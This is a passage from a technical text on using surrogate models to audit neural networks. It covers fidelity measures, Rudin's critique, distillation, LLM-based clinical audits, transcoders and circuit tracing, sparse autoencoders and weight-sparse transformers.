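and that of $x_1$ is 0.51. So the surrogate, whose R² is within 0.03 of the original's, assigns nearly half the credit to a reading that the original ignores.

We could train the surrogate to reproduce the original's outputs instead of the labels. With both readings available, it would match the original exactly. But with only $x_2$, it has to estimate the output the original would have produced with $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a good basis for that estimate, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ falls only to 0.38. These Shapley values are observational, so they don't show what would happen if $x_2$ changed.

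Another difficulty in scoring attribution methods with such a surrogate is that the choice of features can reveal the label. This can happen because many methods explain one class at a time, and the experimenter may ask for an explanation of the *true* class. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation of why the patient will be readmitted may drop the word "denies", and a model given the remaining words will then predict readmission more confidently. On all three medical datasets, many methods given the true label made the surrogate predict better from selected features than from the complete input. The researchers attribute most of this to leaked labels, because methods that weren't given the label showed much less of it.

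The AUROC figures suggest that a team could avoid this problem by deploying the network trained on random gaps, if it performs as well as the original. Hase and colleagues similarly trained the task network itself on texts with blanked words. The gaps in training should resemble those the auditor will use later, because training on scattered missing words does little to prepare a network for a missing paragraph.

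## Training a simple model to imitate the network

The new networks in a remove-and-retrain test learn from the correct labels, so their training doesn't reward agreement with the original. An imitating surrogate learns from the original's outputs instead, mistakes included. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the original network and record its outputs.
2. Fit a simple model to those outputs, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, an additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each feature) or a smaller neural network.
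3. Measure prediction fidelity, which is how closely the two models' outputs match, on inputs left out of the fitting.
4. Inspect the simple model, and assume that the original relies on the same features.

When the surrogate is a neural network, engineers call this distillation. The original is then the teacher and the surrogate is the student.

### Measuring prediction fidelity

Let $f$ be the original and $g$ the surrogate. For classifiers the usual measure is agreement, the share of $n$ inputs that both models put in the same class:

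$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{class}_f(x_i) = \text{class}_g(x_i)\}$$

For scores it is R², with the original's output in place of the true answer:

$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

Agreement does not take into account how confident each model is. If the original network puts a loan applicant's chance of default at 51 per cent and the surrogate puts it at 99 per cent, the case still counts as a match because both predict default.

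Accurate classifiers also agree often even when neither was trained to imitate the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that a model with 95 per cent accuracy must agree with any model with 75 per cent accuracy on at least 70 per cent of cases. It can agree with a model with 55 per cent accuracy on at most 60 per cent. So 90 per cent agreement with the original means little until we know how often an independently trained model would agree with it.

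Training a surrogate to imitate the original network is different from training it on the task, even when the two resulting surrogates have similar fidelity scores. If the original uses only the first of our two noisy readings, a linear surrogate trained to imitate it also gives no weight to the second. A linear surrogate trained on the true target uses both readings, yet its R² with the original is still 0.97.

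Developers who distil networks often train the student on both the teacher's outputs and the true labels. An auditor should leave the labels out, because training on them leads the surrogate to correct the network's mistakes that the auditor is looking for.

### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the original network across all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. LIME, which Wong and colleagues used to describe deep features, is local. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs them through the original network, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the input.

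Global and local surrogates can give very different answers. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on noisy data from the function $x \sin(x)$, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network learned the function well, with an R² of 0.98. But the function is symmetric about zero, so the straight line that fits it best is flat. Someone who read that line as a global surrogate would conclude that $x$ doesn't matter, although it is the network's only input. A local line would have a slope of about 1.4 at $x = 1$ and −1.4 at $x = -1$, and each would be correct near its point.

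The global surrogate's low fidelity is a clear warning here, since its R² with the network is about zero. A local surrogate can have high fidelity and still mislead someone who applies it outside the region where it was fitted. Averaging local surrogates doesn't necessarily help, because their slopes can cancel out, as they do here at 1 and −1.

### Rudin's argument against surrogate explanations

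Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on surrogates to explain models used for decisions such as bail and parole. (She is also one of the researchers behind model class reliance.) Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that reproduces most of its behaviour.
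2. If the explanation matched the original everywhere, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So an explanation that is simpler than the original must be wrong for some inputs.
4. Nobody knows for certain which inputs those are.
5. So nobody can trust the explanation in a given case, or the black box that it is meant to explain.

Cynthia Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent.

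Rudin has another objection, which applies even to a surrogate that makes almost no errors. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. Offered as an explanation, it would wrongly suggest to a black defendant that the model predicted his arrest because of his race. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions she would replace the black box with a readable model, and she reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

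The claim that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere isn't true in general, because a complicated model can compute a simple function. Consider a small network that computes

$$f(x) = \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$$

This equals $x$ for every input, so the surrogate $g(x) = x$ is simpler and always matches the network. Rudin would say that such a network was interpretable all along, but nobody would know that until they had found the simpler form. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the problems that exact optimisation methods can address. It also says that scale remains a challenge, so an auditor of a large network probably can't count on achieving this. If two models match on every possible input, any finding about how the output responds to an input feature carries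 over, but findings about deep features don't, because the surrogate doesn't contain those units.

An auditor who can query the original can also check whether the surrogate is wrong about a particular case by running that case through both models and comparing the outputs. Matching outputs don't answer the objection about race, though. To address that, she has to change the race on the defendant's record, leave everything else the same, and query the original again.

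A known error rate can be good enough for claims about groups. If the simple model and the network agree on 90 per cent of loan applications, their overall refusal rates can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. But they could disagree on every application from a district that supplies a tenth of the total, so agreement should be measured separately for each group being described. Rudin seems right about explanations given to individuals, since it doesn't help a defendant to know that most other people's explanations were correct.

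When many surrogates have similar fidelity, a company can also pick one that makes a biased model look fair. Vidal and Ferry note that explanations can be manipulated.

### Comparing the imitation with a model of the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two readable models instead of one. They wanted to audit risk scores that they couldn't query. They had only records of people, with each person's score and what that person later did. One model imitated the scores, and the other predicted the outcomes. Both were additive models fitted to the same records:

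$$g(x) = c + \sum_{j} s_j(x_j) + \sum_{j < k} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, each $s_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $s_{jk}$ is a surface for a pair of features. Because the models are sums, we can subtract one model's curve from the other's for each feature. For an original that uses only the first of the two readings, the differences are 0.909 − 0.625 = +0.284 for the first and 0 − 0.3125 = −0.3125 for the second, so the original relies too much on the first reading and too little on the second. Because the records and the type of model are the same, a difference is more likely to come from the original than from a quirk of the records or the model type.

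The researchers first tried this on scores whose workings they knew. One was a simple score for weapon possession, built from records of police stops in New York:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{suspicious object} + 1 \times \text{sight or sound of crime} + 1 \times \text{bulge in clothing}$$

The surrogate model recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a coefficient of zero. It is exactly equivalent to the original, but it was easy to find because the original was already a short sum.

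A harder test used the Chicago police's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said the score used eight of the 16 features in the records. The model trained to imitate the score assigned importance to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The model trained on outcomes did assign importance to the unused features, so as a surrogate it would have wrongly indicated that the score uses them.

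COMPAS was much harder to imitate. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and the imitation's typical error was about 2 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, did no better. The two additive models treated the number of past offences similarly, but the imitation assigned higher risk to African Americans and women than the outcome model did, and lower risk to white defendants and men. The researchers note that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

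They suspected that their records lacked some of the features COMPAS uses. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, both models should make larger errors on the same people. The two models' errors were correlated for COMPAS (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.13), but the correlation was close to zero for the other scores. Adding 3,000 people to the imitation's training data lowered its error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

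Missing features make the finding about race hard to interpret. Suppose again that the original uses only the first reading, but the auditor's records contain only the second. An imitation fitted to those records gives the second reading a weight of 0.76, although the original ignores it. Race could stand in for an unrecorded answer on the COMPAS questionnaire in the same way. The result is therefore evidence that the scores differ by race in a way the recorded features and outcomes don't account for, but not that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues included race to detect bias in the scores whether or not COMPAS used it.

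### Students that don't match their teachers

Rudin attributes the mismatch to the surrogate being simpler, but Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that a student can fail to match its teacher even when both have the same architecture.

In an easy case, researchers trained a small network (the teacher) on 200 handwritten digits, then trained a second network of the same design (the student) to imitate it on a much larger set of images. As expected, the two agreed on over 99 per cent of test images. The researchers then tried a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Student and teacher agreed on less than 80 per cent of test photographs, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it was not a perfect copy.

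Agreement between student and teacher reached 86 per cent when the teacher was an ensemble of five networks and the training was carefully tuned. Students trained to imitate a different teacher served as a control. They often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Much of the 86 per cent therefore probably came from both models being accurate, rather than from anything the student had learned about that particular teacher.

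The main problem was optimisation. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used to train them. In one test with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data to 83 per cent after 5,000. It reached nearly 100 per cent when the researchers started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones, with the teacher's making up at least 37.5 per cent. A matching set of weights therefore existed, but training from a random start didn't find it. This difficulty mostly concerns surrogates that are neural networks, because ordinary least squares finds the best linear imitation directly.

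Later work partly revises these findings. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and compared distilled students with students trained on labels. Agreement with the teacher never reached 100 per cent, but it tended to rise more where distillation improved accuracy more. In image classifiers, the distilled students' internal features were more similar to the teacher's than the label-trained students' features were, but in language models they were often less similar.

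*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilling language models brought the student's responses closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this closeness correlated only weakly with the student's performance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best-performing student is the one that most closely matches the teacher.

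### Fidelity on new data

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. The R² between the $x_1$-only surrogate and the two-feature model is 0.97 on ordinary data. When the faulty instrument adds 2 to every reading of $x_2$, the R² falls to 0.55, although neither model has changed.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show a similar drop in transformers. Their surrogates are copies of the original with one part simplified, not separate models trained on its outputs. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. The original networks were almost perfect, even on bracket patterns absent from training, but their accuracy was about 75 per cent on strings nested more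 deeply than any in training.

The researchers then simplified the network's attention by projecting the vectors that control it onto a few main directions, a common first step in interpreting a network. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, its predictions diverged considerably, and it often failed where the original succeeded. Another simplification forced each position to attend to only one earlier position. It matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. An auditor could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the original handles new inputs, depending on the simplification.

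The same kind of gap appeared in transformers that complete computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions, and the simplified versions matched them better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was large for words repeated from earlier in the function. For these words, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

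A likely reason is that these simplifications keep whatever varies most in the data, but a feature that varies little can still be essential for unusual inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two main components of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more.

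Fidelity doesn't fall on every kind of new data. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The R² between the two models' predictions was about 0.65 for both the middle incomes and the top tenth, but only 0.29 for the bottom tenth. The surrogate was much less accurate than the network on the middle incomes but more accurate on the top tenth. So steady fidelity isn't evidence that the network still works well on the new data.

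In Eshbaugh's other main example, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate's predictions had an R² of 0.92 with the network's predictions but only 0.67 with the true costs. The network had an R² of 0.87 with the true costs, and a plain linear model trained on those costs had 0.78. He concludes that a surrogate can reproduce most of a network's behaviour while missing whatever makes the network better than a simple model.

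The conclusion is sound, but the figures are odd. When linear models are fitted by least squares and scored on the same data, the surrogate can do worse than the plain linear model only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern. Here the plain linear model's R² is 0.78 and the surrogate's is 0.67, so that pattern would account for 0.11 of the variance, out of the network's total error of 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe. Some of the gap may come from sampling error or an imperfectly fitted surrogate.

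### A clinical audit with planted flaws

These experiments all compare outputs, but an auditor also wants to know whether she would find a serious fault. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* by planting faults.

The researchers used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models, which included logistic regressions, additive models, tree ensembles and neural networks. Each model predicted either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. The researchers then made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three kinds of fault: a predicted risk that was too low for some subgroup, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, audited each of the 32 models three times. The researchers didn't tell it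 which models were flawed, and it could only submit made-up patients and receive predictions. For each model, it had to write a surrogate formula and list any problems.

For comparison, an analyst fitted a mostly additive surrogate to each model, and the researchers wrote a script to search for the three kinds of flaw.

| | Language model | Analyst's surrogate | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the surrogate | 128 (median) | 42 | None |
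| R² with the audited model | 0.976 | 0.959 | None |
| Average error in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 | None |
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs (23 of 24 models) | Not tested | 24 of 24 models |

*From Liu and Yang.*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. When the predicted risk is 50 per cent, an error of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points, and one of 0.186 is nearly 5. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with average errors of 0.269 for the language model's surrogates and 0.302 for the analyst's. The language model's surrogates were more faithful, but a formula with 128 terms is hard for a clinician to take in quickly.

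Nobody used the analyst's surrogates to look for flaws, so the study doesn't show how many they would have revealed. The researchers also judged the language model's problem reports separately from its surrogates. The 69 successes are therefore evidence about auditing a model by querying it, not about reading a surrogate.

The fidelity figures are not enough to tell whether a surrogate captured a planted flaw. Each subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for 6 to 13 per cent of patients. A surrogate that missed the flaw but was otherwise perfect would have an average error of only 0.06 to 0.13, which is lower than the analyst's average. In one tree ensemble, the researchers reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the predictions for 1 per cent of patients by an average of 3.85, enough to turn a risk of 98 per cent into 50 per cent. Missing this flaw would add only about 0.04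 to the average error. The language model reported it in all three runs.

The language model also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these reports against the audited model, and 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. In 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, the language model listed at least one problem. None of the script's reports failed, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and designed it around the same test. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds, so neither result shows how well an auditor would do with an unexpected kind of flaw.

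The researchers also asked the language model to find relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect in the models. Of the 601 it found in the eight clean models, only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Many of these relationships may well be in the models, but a clinician who wants to learn about stroke would have to test them on patients.

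## Readable stand-ins for language models

Decision trees and sums of curves are too simple to imitate a language model well, so researchers who want a readable surrogate usually build another neural network. Some replace parts of the original with parts that are easier to interpret. Others train a new model in which most of the weights are zero.

Both groups work on transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately:

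$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 x)$ is the activation of one neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of important neurons may explain little. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate the concepts again. It is a small network with a very large number of units, and it learns to reproduce a list of activations $x$ with only a few of those units active at a time:

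$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a, \qquad \text{minimise } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on activity. Researchers call these units features and the whole collection a dictionary. We call the units dictionary features to distinguish them from input features and deep features.

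A transcoder has the same design, but it predicts an MLP's *output* from the MLP's input, so it is an imitating surrogate for one part of the network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

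### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a surrogate for a whole language model this way. They work at Anthropic, and they applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a dictionary feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of every later layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

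where $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. The replacement model uses these imitations instead of the MLPs and keeps the original's attention layers.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the match rate, while leaving out the original's mistakes may have raised it.

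Small errors in each layer can add up to a failure rate like this. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently left the top prediction unchanged 96 per cent of the time, all 17 together would do so about half the time. Also, the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later layers receive activations that its earlier errors have altered.

### Loss recovered

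Researchers often express the damage from such a replacement as a percentage of "loss recovered". A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct next token. The percentage compares the replacement with a baseline in which somebody has ablated the activations altogether:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

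A replacement can have a high recovery score and still be much worse than the original at predicting text. Suppose the original's loss is 2, the replacement's is 3 and the ablated model's is 13. Recovery is then 10/11, or 91 per cent, but the typical probability on the correct token falls from 13.5 per cent in the original to 5 per cent in the replacement. That is equivalent to going from a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 20.

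The percentage is high because the baseline is bad. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the ablated model is worse than random guessing. If the baseline were a crude but working model with a loss of 5, the same replacement would recover only 67 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask for the three losses used to calculate the percentage. With the original baseline, even 99 per cent recovery leaves the loss 0.11 higher than the original model's, and the average doesn't show which abilities have suffered.

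### A version fitted to one prompt

The full replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues don't use it to explain individual answers. They build a local replacement model for each prompt, using values recorded while the original processed that prompt. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the main adjustment as adding the reconstruction error back in, so that each layer's MLP output matches the original's.

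| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Transcoder's imitation | Imitation plus a fixed error term |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Copied from the original |
| Scaling of the residual stream | Computed afresh | Copied from the original |
| Same top token as the original | 50% of test prompts | Always, on the prompt it was built for |

The error terms guarantee the perfect match in the last row, so it is no evidence that the two models work alike. In the example with two noisy readings, the original computes $0.625x_1 + 0.3125x_2$ and the surrogate computes $0.909x_1$. When both readings are 1, the original's output is 0.9375 and the surrogate's is 0.909, so we add a fixed error term of 0.0284 to make them agree exactly. If $x_2$ then rises by 2, the original's output rises by 0.625, but the corrected surrogate's doesn't change.

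The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active dictionary features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects them. Because the attention patterns and the scaling are fixed, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active. The researchers then prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

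Each of the two fixes leaves something out. The error terms affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show how they arise from the prompt. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused. An auditor who ranked the words of that prompt by their paths through the graph could badly underrate the influence of some of them.

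With frozen attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

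### Testing the graph on the original

Ameisen and colleagues use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test on the original network. They change a dictionary feature's activation, work out how that would alter the MLP outputs, and put the altered outputs into the original network. Then they check whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59. In the graph, one set of paths computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact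 numbers.

A broader test on 20 prompts ablated every feature in each graph. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured in the original model. This is good support for using graphs to decide what to test, though many individual edges could still be wrong.

These interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers froze the attention patterns in the original model too, so an effect might disappear, or a new one appear, if attention could change. They also point out that the method almost guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. Only effects at least two steps away really test the graph. In the case studies, they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature to a negative value because setting it to zero had too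 little effect.

The researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original. They compared the effects by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two effects point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. A claim about neighbouring layers is therefore more likely to hold for the original than one about a long chain of steps.

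### Transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also imitate every MLP perfectly and still give the wrong account of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a toy network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the right answer. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned first-layer features that recognise whole combinations of the four inputs and write the final answer directly. According to this surrogate, the answer doesn't depend on the two XORs. In the original, cutting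 the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. Its penalty grows with a feature's activation times the length of all its output weights, taken together as one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers has output weights of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while two separate features, one for each layer, would have lengths totaling 2. For 16 layers, the totals are 4 and 16. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

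The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true steps. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the same researchers found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same model did not show this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk after noticing that their transcoder collapsed a seven-step chain of features about Copenhagen into features in a single layer.

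The toy surrogate still correctly shows which inputs matter, but it misrepresents the intermediate steps, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or looked it up.

### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed gives a different description of the same network, whereas retraining a classifier this way gives a different classifier. Any disagreement between the two autoencoders' descriptions must therefore come from the autoencoders.

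*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. When autoencoders with about 131,000 units were trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. The same problem appeared in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. Designs that penalise activity, as in the formula above, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the most active units. The paper concludes that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

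Two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations equally well with different features, so overall scores can hide differences between them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but this does not rule out that different seeds produced different features.

Findings by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* make the result less worrying. They estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature made little difference, and many unstable features responded only to rare details of wording.

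However, groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space under every seed, even though the individual features differed, so they weren't just noise. For example, if a network stores something as a position on a plane, one autoencoder may describe the position by how far north and how far east it is, and another by how far north-east and how far north-west. Their features span the same plane, even though none match. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature in one dictionary should look for it in a second and, if it isn't there, check whether a group of features covers the same region.

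An auditor may be able to do without a learned dictionary of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons. This conflicts with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders did better than neurons on every measure they tried. But neurons are part of the original network, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. That is a considerable advantage in an audit, even if the resulting graph is harder to read.

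### Training a model with few connections

The other approach is to train a readable model from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

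They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the smallest circuit that could do each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model with the same overall loss.

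The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, as does one open bracket among 5, so the circuit should fail to distinguish a long nested list from a short flat one. The researchers confirmed that the complete sparse model fails on long nested lists and found that dense models of similar ability fail in the same way.

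This finding carries over from the surrogate to dense models, as the researchers showed by running the test on dense models too. But the test only shows how the models behave. A dense model might fail on long lists because it takes the same average, or because something else prevents it from tracking distant brackets.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable language models.

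### Bridges to a dense model

The models in those experiments learned from code, without reference to any particular dense model, so their circuits are weak evidence about how a given dense model works. To explain one that already exists, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with a set of *bridges*, one before each attention part and each MLP. A bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts them back. Besides predicting the next token, training has three aims:

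1. The conversions should be accurate. This term adds up the normalised squared errors between $f_i(h_i^d)$ and $h_i^s$, and between $g_i(h_i^s)$ and $h_i^d$.
2. If the dense model processes the text up to point $i$, and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's own output $y^d$.
3. The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

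Written out, with $S_i$ and $D_i$ for the rest of the sparse and dense models after point $i$, the last two terms are

$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

These terms are much stricter than matching outputs, because they require the two models to be interchangeable at every point. A four-layer model has eight parts, so there are 256 ways to mix the two models by taking each part from one or the other. Training still covers only the mixtures that switch models once, which number fewer than twenty.

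The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model, using the quotation-mark task. They hand-picked a channel of the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They measured how its activation changed when a single mark replaced a double one, and used the bridge to convert that change into a change in the dense model's activations. When they applied the converted change to the dense model as it processed a double-quoted string, the probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.

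In the second test, the dense model had to predict either a colon, which follows `while True`, or a new line, which follows `return True`. The same procedure made it more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, though the effect was less steep.

Because the final measurement is on the dense model, these tests show that its activations at the chosen point contain a direction that affects the choice of quotation mark. They also show that someone who has studied only the sparse model can find that direction through the bridge.

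These results don't establish that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same way as the sparse model. The researchers changed the dense model at one point and measured its final output, so they didn't test the steps before that point or the connections after it. A dense model that identified the mark with fifty neurons could respond to the change in the same way as one that used two. The dense model might also store the same information elsewhere. An auditor could probably have found a similar direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations for one kind of string from those for the other.

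The two tests also used different sparse models, so no single surrogate passed both. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain everything.

### Pruned circuits that mislead

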